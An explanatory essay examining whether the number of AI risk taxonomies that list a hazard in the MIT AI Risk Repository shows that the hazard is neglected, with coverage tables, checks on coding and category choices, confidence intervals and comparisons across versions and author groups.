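# Does how often AI risk taxonomies list a hazard show how important it is?

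## The inference from rarely listed to neglected

A risk taxonomy sorts the possible harms of artificial intelligence (AI), or the causes of those harms, into named categories. Universities, companies and governments have published dozens of these taxonomies, most after 2020, and their categories differ widely. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) summarises two recent examples. Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI divide the risks of general-purpose AI into misuse, loss of control, accidents and systemic risks. Perlo and colleagues divide the risks of robots and other AI systems with a physical body into informational, economic, social and physical risks.

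AI risk taxonomies list hazards, which are sources or types of possible harm, such as AI-enabled fraud or a race between developers. Reviewers who gather many taxonomies can count how many list each hazard. Readers often take a low count as a sign that people are neglecting the hazard and should work on it more. That may well be true of a particular hazard, but the count alone does not establish it.

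### Building the Repository

The MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database run by researchers at MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, provides a detailed count of this kind. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team built it. On 4 April 2024 they searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, and seven preprint servers for records that combined a term for AI with a term for classification (such as "framework" or "taxonomy") and a term for harm (such as "risk" or "hazard"). These searches, a check of references and citations, and a first round of expert suggestions produced 17,288 unique records. The reviewers screened 7,945 of them, using software that learned from their decisions which records to show next, and stopped when their stopping rules indicated that few relevant records remained. They read 91 documents in full and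 kept 43.

The team included only documents that proposed their own structured classification of AI risks, and only if the classification applied across sectors and places. It left out documents about a single industry, tool or category of risk, so even a thorough paper solely about types of unfair decision-making did not qualify.

The collection has since grown through recommendations. Version 1 (August 2024) had 43 documents, version 2 (December 2024) had 56, version 3 (April 2025) had 65, and version 4 (December 2025) has 74. Over that period, experts and members of the public proposed 122 further documents, and the team accepted 31. Including the nine that experts suggested at the outset, 40 of the 74 documents were recommended, and only 21 came from the database search. The collection is therefore broad but not a random sample. It comprises 25 peer-reviewed articles, 26 preprints, 8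 conference papers and 15 reports.

Five members of the team then copied every category and subcategory of risk from these documents, in the original wording and with page numbers, and made each one an entry in the database. For example, "Privacy risks" would be one entry, and a subcategory about leaking sensitive information would be another. The database grew from 777 entries in version 1 to 1,725 in version 4. Two of the 74 documents contributed no entries.

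In the last stage, the team coded the entries, which means it assigned each one to a common category. It started with a taxonomy of language-model risks that Weidinger and colleagues published in 2022, and revised it whenever entries did not fit. Most of the entries that did not fit the original taxonomy concerned AI systems that fail or behave unsafely, attacks on AI systems, and competition between developers or other failures of governance. The resulting scheme had seven broad domains, divided into 23 subdomains in version 1. The team later added a subdomain for risks that arise when several AI systems interact. One reviewer coded each entry, choosing the single most relevant subdomain even if the entry touched on several. The team coded 1,506 entries, or 87%; the others were too vague or did not describe a risk as the team defined it.

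The team also sorted the entries by whether a human or an AI system causes the harm, whether the harm is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after the system's release. Coverage by subdomain comes only from the first sorting.

### The coverage table

The coding produces two measures. Coverage is the percentage of reviewed documents that list a hazard at least once. Entry share is the percentage of risk entries across all documents that fall under the hazard. The figures below, in descending order of coverage, are for version 4 and come from the supplement that Slattery and colleagues issued with the paper in March 2026. The first digit of each hazard's number gives its domain: discrimination and toxicity (1), privacy and security (2), misinformation (3), malicious actors and misuse (4), human-computer interaction (5), socioeconomic and environmental harm (6), and AI system safety,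 failures and limitations (7).

| Subdomain | Coverage | Entry share |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 63% | 6% |
| 4.2 Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm | 60% | 5% |
| 2.1 Compromise of privacy | 56% | 5% |
| 7.3 Lack of capability or robustness | 56% | 8% |
| 4.1 Disinformation, surveillance, and influence at scale | 51% | 6% |
| 7.1 AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values | 49% | 7% |
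| 6.2 Increased inequality and decline in employment quality | 44% | 4% |
| 6.1 Power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits | 41% | 4% |
| 6.6 Environmental harm | 38% | 4% |
| 3.1 False or misleading information | 37% | 3% |
| 4.3 Fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation | 37% | 5% |
| 2.2 AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks | 34% | 7% |
| 5.2 Loss of human agency and autonomy | 34% | 3% |
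| 1.2 Exposure to toxic content | 33% | 8% |
| 5.1 Overreliance and unsafe use | 33% | 4% |
| 6.3 Economic and cultural devaluation of human effort | 32% | 2% |
| 7.4 Lack of transparency or interpretability | 30% | 3% |
| 6.5 Governance failure | 27% | 4% |
| 7.2 AI possessing dangerous capabilities | 26% | 5% |
| 6.4 Competitive dynamics | 21% | 1% |
| 1.3 Unequal performance across groups | 16% | 1% |
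| 3.2 Pollution of information ecosystem and loss of consensus reality | 16% | 1% |
| 7.6 Multi-agent risks | 7% | 3% |
| 7.5 AI welfare and rights | 3% | <1% |

"Competitive dynamics" is the race between companies or states that can lead them to release unsafe systems. "Pollution of information ecosystem" refers to personalised misinformation that leaves groups of people without a shared picture of the facts. "AI welfare and rights" concerns the treatment of AI systems that might be sentient. The project's web page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, lists fraud as 4.2 and cyberattacks as 4.3, the reverse of the order in the paper.

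Low coverage is normal in this table. Only five of the 24 subdomains appear in more than half of the documents, and the mean is about 35%, so a hazard that two thirds of the taxonomies omit has about average coverage. The median document covers 8 subdomains, and the range is 1 to 20. The supplement uses "least frequently mentioned" only for the four subdomains at 20% or below: AI welfare, multi-agent risks, pollution of the information ecosystem, and unequal performance across groups. Competitive dynamics is just above that cutoff.

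The two columns also rank hazards differently. Toxic content has a larger entry share than unfair discrimination, although about half as many documents list it. Multi-agent risks and false or misleading information each have a 3% entry share, but coverage is 7% for the first and 37% for the second. A document that splits one hazard into twenty subcategories adds twenty entries but counts only once towards coverage. Coverage is therefore the better guide to how many groups of authors thought a hazard worth listing, while entry share is closer to a measure of how finely they described it.

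The lowest percentages in the table represent few documents; AI welfare's 3% is two documents. Percentages have also changed as the collection grew. MIT's computer science and AI laboratory (CSAIL) reported competitive dynamics at 12% in version 1, and the figure is 21% in version 4.

### Four steps from a count to a priority

Written out in full, the inference has four steps:

1. Few documents list the hazard.
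2. So the hazard gets little attention.
3. The hazard matters as much as others that more documents list.
4. So the hazard deserves more effort.

Someone applying this inference to the race between AI developers would argue that few people are working on the race, because about one taxonomy in five lists it. They would add that the race is as serious as unfair discrimination, which three times as many taxonomies list, and conclude that funders and governments should do more about the race.

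The words "matters" and "deserves" hide three separate ideas, which a household example can keep apart. Suppose a family owns an old house and looks ahead ten years. It puts the chance of a burglary at 1 in 10, with a loss of €2,000, and the chance of a burst pipe in the loft at 1 in 20, with damage of €20,000. Severity is how much harm a hazard would do if it happened, so the pipe is ten times as severe. Importance is the harm to be expected from a hazard, combining probability and severity over a stated period. In the simplest case one multiplies the two:

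- burglary: 0.10 × €2,000 = €200
- burst pipe: 0.05 × €20,000 = €1,000

The pipe is five times as important, though less likely to cause trouble.

Tractability is how much a given amount of added effort would reduce the harm. If €50 of insulation halves the chance of a burst pipe, it cuts the expected loss by €500, so the pipe is highly tractable. Subsidence with a 1 in 100 chance of causing €100,000 of damage has the same importance, €1,000. But if no work the family could afford would make subsidence less likely or less costly, its tractability is close to nil.

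A hazard is neglected if it receives fewer resources than its importance and tractability warrant. A family that has spent €400 on locks and nothing on insulating the pipe is neglecting the pipe. It has also spent nothing on subsidence, but that isn't neglect, because the money would have achieved nothing.

Suppose finally that the family picks up ten leaflets on home safety, of which nine list burglary (90% coverage) and one lists burst pipes (10%). The sums above would be the same if nine had listed burst pipes and one had listed burglary. If a previous owner had already insulated the loft properly, burst pipes would still have 10% coverage but would no longer be neglected.

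With the terms fixed, one can say what evidence each claim requires.

Counting can show that few documents list a hazard, but it requires a collection of documents assembled by a stated rule, categories that different coders would apply in the same way, and some idea of what number is low. The Repository does well on the first requirement. On the second, Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they have not formally studied whether outsiders would sort risks as they did.

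The claim that the hazard gets little attention is about what people do, and most of the evidence for or against it lies outside the taxonomies, in research papers, specialist staff, budgets, tests that developers run before release, and laws and the officials who enforce them. Adding a hazard to a list takes a few lines and commits nobody to act on it, so a hazard could appear in every taxonomy while no one worked on it. The opposite error is easier to make with the Repository, because it excludes works devoted to one category of risk. A hazard could therefore have its own journals, conferences and institutes and still rank near the bottom of the table.

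The assumption readers most often make without noticing is that a rarely listed hazard matters as much as more widely listed ones. This does not follow from the count. A sceptic could argue instead that dozens of informed authors left the hazard out because they judged it minor, and a low count fits both views equally well. Choosing between them requires estimates of probability and severity from another source, such as forecasts, records of past incidents, or expert ratings. In the 2026 Delphi study (a survey in several anonymous rounds), for example, 272 experts rated the same 24 categories.

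To conclude that a hazard deserves more effort, we also need to know how much people already spend on it and what further spending would achieve. A hazard can be important, rarely listed and worked on by few people even when nothing useful can be done about it at present.

The argument can therefore fail at several independent points. When testing a particular claim of neglect, it is usually best to start with the assumption of equal importance, because the number of listings gives the least evidence about it.

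### How the Repository's authors use the counts

Slattery and colleagues draw several conclusions from their figures, some much stronger than others. The most modest is that existing taxonomies are incomplete, so anyone who relies on one or two of them will miss some risks. Peter Slattery, who leads the project, said in an interview for the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, *MIT Researchers Create an AI Risk Repository* (2024), that many readers may believe they have the full picture when they have "significant blind spots". At that time the average document covered 34% of the subdomains and the best covered 70%. The count is enough to support this conclusion, because a checklist with missing items is a poor one however important those items are. The 2026 paper proposes a similarly modest remedy, that future taxonomies should cover a wider range of risks and authors should stop duplicating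 the categories that everyone already has.

Elsewhere the paper goes further, describing AI welfare and multi-agent risks as missing from most frameworks "despite their potential significance". Its reason for including AI welfare is that nobody can yet confidently rule out that advanced systems will be sentient. Its reason for including multi-agent risks is that AI systems increasingly act on their own and interact with one another. These reasons are of the right type because they concern the hazards themselves rather than how often they are listed, but they are brief, and neither comes with a probability or an estimate of harm. In the 2024 interview Slattery said he was surprised that so few documents mentioned AI welfare, competitive dynamics and the pollution of the information ecosystem. His surprise implies that he already thought these hazards belonged on the list, but he does not defend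 that view in the interview.

The paper also says that the database can guide research priorities, and gives the example that risks humans cause before a system's release "receive minimal attention". This infers attention from listing, since the paper measured the share of entries in taxonomies. The paper also makes an inference in the opposite direction, saying that the mapping reveals "safe harbors" for innovation, areas where people understand the risks well and can manage them. The coding covers the type of harm, its cause, its intent and its timing, so evidence of how well people understand a risk or can manage it would have to come from elsewhere.

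But Slattery and colleagues also state that they "could not capture risk likelihood, severity, or interactions between risks". After reporting that 62% of entries concern harms after release and 13% concern harms before it, they add that the right balance would depend on evidence about frequency and severity, which their review does not supply. They ask other researchers to assess likelihood and severity to help people prioritize the risks. On a fair reading, they suggest where neglect might be found but do not claim to have found it. Quoting the 3% for AI welfare as proof of neglect goes beyond what they claim.

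When the first version came out, MIT CSAIL's announcement quoted Neil Thompson, who heads MIT FutureTech, on the project's larger aim. He said the team wanted a comprehensive checklist first, which it would then use to find shortcomings in how organisations respond. If everyone concentrated on one type of risk while "overlooking others of similar importance", that would be something to notice and address. The phrase "of similar importance" openly states the third step of the inference, and Thompson is talking about risks that organisations overlook. Under the plan in the announcement, experts would first evaluate and rank the risks. The team would then read the public documents of AI developers and other large companies to see whether their responses were in proportion to the experts' concerns. The plan would therefore use the taxonomies to list the hazards, expert judgement to assess their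 importance, and company documents to assess how much attention they receive.

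## Checking the count: units, categories, coding and versions

Reviewers' choices can produce a low coverage figure, so the figure needs checking before anyone explains it. The main example here is the race between AI developers, which the Repository calls competitive dynamics. Most of the figures come from version 3 (April 2025) because its paper includes a grid showing which documents list which subdomains, so anyone can recount them. Slattery and colleagues left two of version 3's 65 documents out of the percentages because neither presented a risk they could code. Coverage is therefore a share of 63 documents, and each document counts for 1.6 percentage points.

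### Documents or entries

Toxic content has a larger entry share than unfair discrimination but about half the coverage. In version 3, 21 documents contain more than 100 entries on toxic content, about five each, while 40 documents contain roughly 85 entries on unfair discrimination, about two each. Authors who list toxic content tend to divide it finely, into hate speech, violence, sexual material, bad advice and so on, but that doesn't necessarily mean they worry about it more.

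Multi-agent risks are the extreme case, with 46 entries from three documents. False or misleading information has 41 entries from 23 documents, and the table lists both as 3% of entries. The paper gives only rounded shares, so these counts are calculated from its breakdown of each subdomain by cause. One of the three multi-agent documents, a report by Hammond and colleagues, is entirely about risks from AI systems that interact. A single long report can therefore give its hazard the same share of entries as a hazard that a third of all taxonomies mention.

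Entry share is also less stable than coverage. In version 1, Slattery and colleagues put unfair discrimination at 8% of entries and toxic content at 6%, but toxic content later had the larger share. Coverage barely changed from its version 1 levels of 63% for discrimination and 34% for toxic content. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, the nine documents added in April 2025 brought about 600 new entries, so about a seventh of the documents supplied more than a third of the entries in version 3. The 13 documents added four months earlier had brought about 300. A few very detailed lists could therefore explain the change in entry shares, which a reader might otherwise take as a shift in interest from discrimination to toxic content.

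Coverage also has a weakness, because a document that gives a hazard one line counts as much as one that gives it a chapter. A compromise is to calculate the share of each document's entries that concern the hazard and then average those shares, which gives every document equal weight. Hammond and colleagues' paper would then have one sixty-third of the weight, however many subcategories it used.

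### Where the categories divide

Competitive dynamics has 21% coverage, but it belongs to the domain of socioeconomic and environmental harm, which has the highest coverage of the seven domains, at 76%. A document counts towards the 76% if it mentions any hazard in that domain, such as job losses, data centres' energy use or concentrated power, so the figure is a very poor measure of how often documents mention competitive dynamics. Misinformation has the lowest coverage of any domain, at 46%, but one of its two subdomains has 37%, which is slightly above the average for subdomains. The other has 16%.

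When two categories merge, their entry shares add up, but their coverage does not, because some documents list both. Merged coverage lies between the larger of the two figures and their sum, depending on how many documents overlap. For misinformation, 23 documents list false or misleading information, 10 list pollution of the information ecosystem, and 4 list both. Merged coverage is therefore 23 + 10 − 4 = 29 documents, or 46%.

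The same sum is possible for any pair of subdomains in the grid. Four of the six subdomains with the lowest coverage have an obvious neighbour.

| Subdomain | Coverage alone | Neighbour | Coverage if merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution of information ecosystem | 16% | False or misleading information | 46% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 17% | Unfair discrimination | 63% |
| Competitive dynamics | 21% | Governance failure | 38% |
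| AI possessing dangerous capabilities | 25% | AI pursuing its own goals | 51% |

The clearest case is unequal performance, which covers systems that work less well for some groups, such as a language model that performs poorly in languages with little training data. All 11 documents that list it also list unfair discrimination. If the team had used one category for both, coverage of discrimination would have stayed at 63% and a rarely listed hazard would have disappeared from the table. Merging competitive dynamics with governance failure is also plausible, since Slattery and colleagues mention the two together when they explain why they extended the original taxonomy. The combined category would have 38% coverage, the same as environmental harm, and few readers would consider it overlooked.

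The team moved these boundaries while it worked. An early draft had a separate category for lethal autonomous weapons. The final scheme groups them with cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons and other means of mass harm, in a subdomain with 57% coverage. A document about malware and a document about armed drones count equally towards that 57%, so autonomous weapons could be listed as rarely as competitive dynamics and the table would not show it. In the last round of revision, the team split the category for AI systems that pursue their own goals, creating a subdomain for dangerous capabilities to separate what a system can do from what it does. Only two documents list dangerous capabilities without also listing conflicting goals.

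None of these divisions is wrong. A regulator who deals with competition between companies has good reason to separate competitive dynamics from weak regulation. But people should choose a division based on how they will use it, before they look at the counts. If a hazard looks rare only under one of several reasonable divisions, its low coverage is weak evidence that authors overlook it. This is partly true of competitive dynamics. AI welfare and multi-agent risks, the two hazards with the lowest coverage, stay rare because they have no obvious neighbouring category to merge with.

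### What the selection rules leave out

Slattery and colleagues left out taxonomies about a single sector or place, as well as book chapters, theses, editorials and anything not in English. They state these rules openly, and each has a practical justification, but the rules do not affect all hazards equally. Taxonomies specific to medicine, for example, probably cover unreliable systems more than a race between developers, and the single-sector rule excludes them.

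The rule excluding documents about only one category of risk affects coverage most directly, because it removes specialist work on a hazard. The team added it after registering the review plan, along with a rule excluding documents on sources of risk or methods of risk assessment, to keep only the most relevant material. The team seems to have applied the single-category rule somewhat flexibly, since the collection includes Hammond and colleagues' report on multi-agent risks. Without that report, coverage of multi-agent risks would fall from 3 of 63 documents to 2 of 62, and the subdomain might lose most of its entries.

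A hazard can also have a document but no category. *Harm to Nonhuman Animals from AI* (Coghlan, 2023) is among the 63, but the Repository has no subdomain for harm to animals, so the coverage table has no row for it. The grid counts the paper only towards environmental harm, and the figure for that subdomain therefore includes a paper on a rather different subject.

In version 3, 203 of the 1,612 entries (about 13%) have no subdomain. When the team sorted all 1,612 by cause, it set aside 135 for lack of information and 87 because they did not meet its definition of a risk, so it would be a mistake to read the 203 as hazards that the scheme fails to recognise. Still, 203 is large compared with the smaller subdomains, such as competitive dynamics, which has only 19 entries from 13 documents. If the uncoded entries included a passing reference to competitive dynamics from each of three more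 documents, the subdomain's coverage would rise from 21% to 25% of documents.

The team built its categories from the entries it found, so a hazard that no document lists cannot appear in the table. Version 1 had no row for multi-agent risks, and a reader could not have told from the table that anything was missing. People who search the bottom of the table for neglected hazards will therefore see only the least common of the hazards that somebody listed. To find a serious hazard that every author has missed, they would need another method.

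### Coding and clerical errors

One member of the team extracted each entry and another coded it. Earlier, when the team was choosing documents, two reviewers judged the same 23 titles and abstracts and agreed on 21. In a later check on a tenth of the full texts, they agreed on all of them. Slattery and colleagues report no similar figure for the coding, and they warn that relying on single reviewers could introduce errors and bias.

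Coders are most likely to disagree when an entry could belong to either of two subdomains. AI-generated disinformation, for instance, could count as misinformation or as misuse. The coder has to choose one, although unclear cases go to the core team, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Updates* (2024). A document that mentions disinformation once therefore adds to the coverage of only one subdomain.

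The grid shows roughly how much this could matter for competitive dynamics. Eight documents list both competitive dynamics and governance failure, five list only competitive dynamics, and 11 list only governance failure. If some of those 11 say that regulators cannot keep up because companies are racing one another, a second coder might reasonably have filed those entries under competitive dynamics. That would raise coverage to 25% if it happened in three documents and to 38% if it happened in all 11. The 38% figure is an outer limit, not a likely result. Errors in the other direction could lower coverage to 13% if all five documents that list only competitive dynamics belonged under governance failure instead. A second person could narrow this range in a few days by coding a random sample of entries without seeing the first person's choices.

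The 2025 paper also contains several visible inconsistencies, and a reader who notices them may wonder whether to trust the rest:

- Rows 45 and 46 do not match between the two grids. The grid by domain credits a paper by Ferrara with all seven domains and a framework from TC260, a Chinese standards committee, with two. In the grid by subdomain, TC260 has 15 subdomains and Ferrara has three. The list of documents in the appendix agrees with the second grid, so the two names in the first are almost certainly the wrong way round.
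- The summary names Gabriel and colleagues' paper on AI assistants as the most comprehensive document, with "19 out of 24 subdomains (70%)". Nineteen out of 24 is 79%. The grid gives Gabriel and colleagues 16 subdomains, and gives 19 to a paper by Gipiškis and colleagues. In the 2024 version, Slattery and colleagues had correctly credited Gabriel and colleagues with 16 out of 23, which is 70%. It looks as though someone updated the counts in the sentence and forgot the name and the percentage.
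- Even 19 is one too few. The row totals omit the column for multi-agent risks, which the team added later. With that column, Gipiškis and colleagues have 20 subdomains, and Hammond and colleagues have one instead of the zero in the grid.
- The paper includes competitive dynamics among the subdomains that at most 20% of documents mention, although 13 out of 63 is 20.6%, which the coverage table rounds to 21%.

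These are slips in labels, totals and prose. A recount of the grid over 63 documents reproduces all 24 coverage figures, so none of the slips affects them. A recount cannot detect an entry that the coder put in the wrong subdomain, because the grid would contain the same error.

The late addition of multi-agent risks raises a more serious doubt. All three documents that list these risks are among the last five in the collection. The first 60 may not mention them, or some may, with their entries left in the subdomains the team chose before this one existed. The paper describes three rounds of changes to the categories, all on version 1 entries, and mentions no recoding of older entries for the new subdomain. Until someone rereads the older documents, the 5% for multi-agent risks is best treated as a minimum.

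### How much 63 documents can show

Suppose the 63 documents were a random draw from a much larger pool of similar taxonomies. How far could coverage in the pool be from the 21% in the draw? A 95% confidence interval gives a range calculated by a method that captures the true figure in about 95 out of 100 such draws. The usual textbook formula works badly with small counts. For AI welfare, which two documents list, it gives a lower limit below zero. The Wilson interval avoids this:

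(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of documents, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For competitive dynamics p is 13/63, or 0.2063, and n is 63. The calculation goes as follows:

- the first two terms: 0.2063 + 0.0305 = 0.2368
- the term after ±: 1.96 × 0.0533 = 0.1045
- the divisor: 1 + 0.0610 = 1.0610
- lower limit: (0.2368 − 0.1045) ÷ 1.0610 = 0.125
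- upper limit: (0.2368 + 0.1045) ÷ 1.0610 = 0.322

So the interval runs from about 12% to 32%. The same formula gives 1% to 11% for AI welfare, 2% to 13% for multi-agent risks, 16% to 37% for dangerous capabilities and 51% to 74% for unfair discrimination.

A good way to compare two hazards is to look only at the documents that list exactly one of them, because the others do not help to show which hazard is more widely listed. Checking whether the hazards' intervals overlap is cruder, since both figures come from the same 63 documents. If the two hazards were equally common in the pool, each document that lists only one would be as likely to list either. The last column below gives the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the one in the grid.

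| Compared with competitive dynamics | Lists only the other hazard | Lists only competitive dynamics | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination (63%) | 32 | 5 | under 0.1% |
| Environmental harm (38%) | 20 | 9 | 6% |
| Governance failure (30%) | 11 | 5 | 21% |
| Dangerous capabilities (25%) | 12 | 9 | 66% |
| Pollution of information ecosystem (16%) | 5 | 8 | 58% |
| Multi-agent risks (5%) | 1 | 11 | 0.6% |
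| AI welfare and rights (3%) | 1 | 12 | 0.3% |

Taxonomies list competitive dynamics less often than unfair discrimination and more often than AI welfare or multi-agent risks, and chance is unlikely to explain either difference. The order in the middle of the ranking is less reliable. It means little that competitive dynamics ranks just below dangerous capabilities and just above unequal performance, and even the 17-point gap between it and environmental harm is not quite secure. Rankings by coverage are better read as three or four broad bands than as places from 1 to 24.

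The true uncertainty is also larger than these intervals suggest, because the documents are not a random sample and some partly repeat others, so the 63 documents carry less information than 63 independent ones would. The collection includes three papers by Weidinger and colleagues, two of which have identical rows in the grid, and both the 2024 and 2025 editions of the international AI safety report led by Yoshua Bengio.

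### Changes between versions

The Repository's growth offers a practical test of the same question, because versions 2 and 3 together added 22 documents to the 41 that the team could code in version 1. The table shows coverage for the six subdomains with the lowest coverage in version 3, with the 22 added documents in a separate column.

| Subdomain | Version 1 (41 documents) | The 22 additions | Version 3 (63 documents) | Version 4 (72 documents) |
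|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI welfare and rights | 2% | 5% | 3% | 3% |
| Multi-agent risks | no category | 14% | 5% | 7% |
| Pollution of information ecosystem | 12% | 23% | 16% | 16% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 20% | 14% | 17% | 16% |
| Competitive dynamics | 12% | 36% | 21% | 21% |
| AI possessing dangerous capabilities | 20% | 36% | 25% | 26% |

Five of the original 41 documents listed competitive dynamics, as did eight of the 22 additions. In the original set, it was listed as often as pollution of the information ecosystem and much less often than unequal performance. With the additions included, it is listed more often than either. In the additions alone, competitive dynamics would not look especially rare, since more of them list it than list toxic content (seven) or governance failure (five).

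Part of the increase comes from the added documents being broader. They list about ten subdomains each, compared with about eight in the original set, so most hazards were likely to gain a little coverage. Coverage of large-scale disinformation and surveillance, for example, rose from 41% to 51%. But coverage of the race rose from 12% to 36%, much more than the difference in breadth would produce. Whatever the reason, the August 2024 figure of about one taxonomy in eight was out of date eight months later.

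The set of least-covered hazards changed much less than their order. The five subdomains with the lowest coverage in version 1 are all among the lowest six in versions 3 and 4. The sixth is multi-agent risks, which had no category at the start. Some of this stability is automatic, because each version contains all the documents from the previous one. The column for only the added documents is a fairer test. In that column, AI welfare, multi-agent risks and unequal performance remain rare, but competitive dynamics and dangerous capabilities do not.

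No subdomain moved by more than three points between versions 3 and 4. This is limited reassurance, because nine new documents could not have moved the figures very far. Coverage of competitive dynamics would have been 18% if none of the nine had listed it and 31% if all of them had. Two did, which makes 15 documents out of 72. The figure is best cited as "15 of 72", with the date of the version (December 2025), so that readers can see how few documents it would take to change it.

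## Why taxonomies list what they list

Even if every entry in the grid is in the right place, a hazard can have low coverage for several reasons. Authors may leave out the race between AI developers because they think it is minor. They may also work for a company in the race, write for a purpose to which the race is irrelevant, start from an earlier list that omits it, or have published before many people worried about it. Some may also omit it because it is harder to measure than, for example, the number of insults in a chatbot's answers.

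These causes can operate together, but they should produce different patterns. For version 3, Slattery and colleagues published the year, type and lead author's employer of each of the 63 documents, so anyone can group the documents and recalculate coverage for each group. The table shows the results for four subdomains. The last three rows group documents by words in their titles, and some documents appear in more than one of these rows.

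| Documents | Number | Toxic content | Unfair discrimination | Competitive dynamics | Governance failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63 | 33% | 63% | 21% | 30% |
| Lead author at a university | 34 | 18% | 59% | 21% | 32% |
| Lead author at a company | 15 | 60% | 67% | 7% | 27% |
| Lead author at a government, international or non-governmental body | 14 | 43% | 71% | 36% | 29% |
| Journal articles and conference papers | 30 | 13% | 63% | 23% | 37% |
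| Preprints, including one website | 22 | 59% | 59% | 14% | 23% |
| Reports | 11 | 36% | 73% | 27% | 27% |
| From 2016–2022 | 16 | 13% | 63% | 19% | 44% |
| From 2023 | 24 | 33% | 54% | 17% | 29% |
| From 2024–2025 | 23 | 48% | 74% | 26% | 22% |
| Title mentions language models, ChatGPT or generative AI | 18 | 72% | 72% | 6% | 17% |
| Title mentions evaluation, assessment or a benchmark | 11 | 91% | 64% | 0% | 0% |
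| Title mentions governance or regulation | 8 | 25% | 88% | 63% | 50% |

Many of the groups are small, so a single document changes the result by 7 points in the company row and 13 points in the last row. With this many comparisons, a few uneven splits will also arise by chance.

### Judged importance

If authors list a hazard because they think it is important, its coverage should be fairly similar across groups of authors, unless they disagree about its importance. Unfair discrimination fits this well, with coverage above 50% in every row, but toxic content does not, with coverage ranging from 13% to 91%.

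A hazard that authors think is important should also appear in short lists, where they have to choose what to include. Of the 17 documents that list five subdomains or fewer, nine include lack of capability or robustness, but only five include unfair discrimination. Of the 46 documents with longer lists, 26 include lack of capability or robustness and 35 include discrimination. Discrimination therefore ranks first in the coverage table because of long lists, where adding another entry takes little effort. Short lists don't purely reflect importance either, because some, such as the one in Coghlan's paper on harm to animals, are short only because their subject is narrow.

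Most documents do not explain their criteria for listing a hazard. Slattery and colleagues found that only eight of the 65 explicitly define risk, and six of those eight define it as some combination of likelihood and severity. Twenty-five documents do not describe their method in any detail. Omissions are harder still to interpret, because a missing hazard could have been either rejected or overlooked. Slattery and colleagues warn readers not to treat a risk's inclusion as an endorsement of its significance.

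Discrimination is probably listed often partly because it is judged important, but the documents contain little direct evidence of this. They contain almost no direct evidence that judgments of importance affect how often the rarely listed hazards appear.

### Who the authors are

People tend to list the hazards they work on, and perhaps to avoid listing those their employers create. If so, how often a hazard is listed will depend on whose taxonomies are in the collection.

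Version 3 comprises 25 peer-reviewed articles, 22 preprints, 6 conference papers and 12 reports. The appendix gives a preprint server's identifier for eight of the "peer-reviewed" articles, so some of them may not have been peer reviewed. Slattery and colleagues call the 12 reports "industry reports" in their discussion, but only one, by the insurer Allianz, comes from a company. Thirty-five of the 65 documents have a corresponding author at a university and 15 have one at a company. The United States, the United Kingdom, China and Germany account for 46 of the documents.

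Developers of the most capable AI systems wrote few of the documents. Slattery and colleagues name Google DeepMind and ByteDance as exceptions, and note that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic co-wrote one of the DeepMind documents. According to the appendix, six documents have lead authors from Google DeepMind (the main text says five). None of the six lists competitive dynamics as a risk.

Only one of the 15 company documents lists the race, a taxonomy led by the start-up Virtue AI that draws on government regulations and corporate policies. Companies may prefer not to describe their own rivalry as a hazard, but this count is weak evidence of that. If the 13 documents that list the race were spread at random, one or fewer would be company documents about 12% of the time. Company documents also list governance failure about as often as university documents do, although it too is an awkward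 subject for companies. Excluding all company documents would raise the race's coverage only from 21% to 25%.

Another possible divide is between AI safety researchers, who concentrate on keeping highly capable systems under control and on extreme risks, and AI ethics researchers, who concentrate on fairness, accountability and harms that are already happening. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often the two groups work together. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used 114 safety keywords, 102 ethics keywords and a language model to select the 6,442 relevant papers, which had 20,690 authors. They labelled each paper by its share of safety and ethics keywords, labelled authors by their papers, and linked co-authors in a network. The network includes only the 4,564 authors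 with at least two papers.

Roytburg and Miller report that 83.1% of links join authors from the same community. The figure is 73.5% for safety researchers' links and 68.2% for ethics researchers' links. The total can exceed both because a link between the communities counts once in the total but also once in each community's figure. To check whether the division could be due to chance, they reassigned the community labels at random across the same network, and separately rewired the links while keeping each author's number of links. The real network was significantly more divided than either randomized version.

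The divide is probably real, but the 83.1% exaggerates it. Authors' labels come from their papers, and co-authors share at least one paper, so they will often have the same label automatically. Random relabelling does not correct for this. Also, 51% of the authors in the network had used keywords from both fields. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between the communities, but this result has received too much emphasis. The figure is 86.4% with random labels, so most of this concentration has nothing to do with safety and ethics. A clearer result is that five steps through the network connect 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, against 21.5% with random labels.

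This divide does not seem to have shaped the taxonomies. Of the 30 documents that list AI systems pursuing their own goals, a central concern of safety research, 19 (63%) also list unfair discrimination, compared with 21 (64%) of the 33 that do not list conflicting goals. The Repository's selection rules may explain this, because they favour broad documents, and a broad taxonomy has to include hazards that its author does not study.

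Roytburg and Miller write that international reports on AI safety have largely neglected bias and fairness, and cite the 2025 report led by Bengio. The grid shows that both the 2024 and 2025 editions list unfair discrimination. Both descriptions could be accurate, since coverage doesn't measure how much space a report gives to a hazard.

### Subject, purpose and ease of measurement

A document about language models should list what language models can do wrong, one about testing should list what a test can detect, and one about governance should list problems that governments might be able to address. These predictions, based on each document's subject, fit the grid better than predictions based on where the authors work.

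By Slattery and colleagues' own count, 11 of the 65 documents focus on language models, although they write that most existing frameworks do. Another 9 are about generative AI, which also produces images and other content, and 26 do not define the type of AI. Language models are still the most common subject among the documents that name a type of AI.

The effect on coverage is still large. Thirteen of the 18 documents with language models, ChatGPT or generative AI in the title list toxic content, compared with 8 of the other 45. One of the 18 lists competitive dynamics, compared with 12 of the 45. Companies and states can race to develop any kind of AI, but an author who sets out to classify a language model's harmful outputs has little reason to discuss such races.

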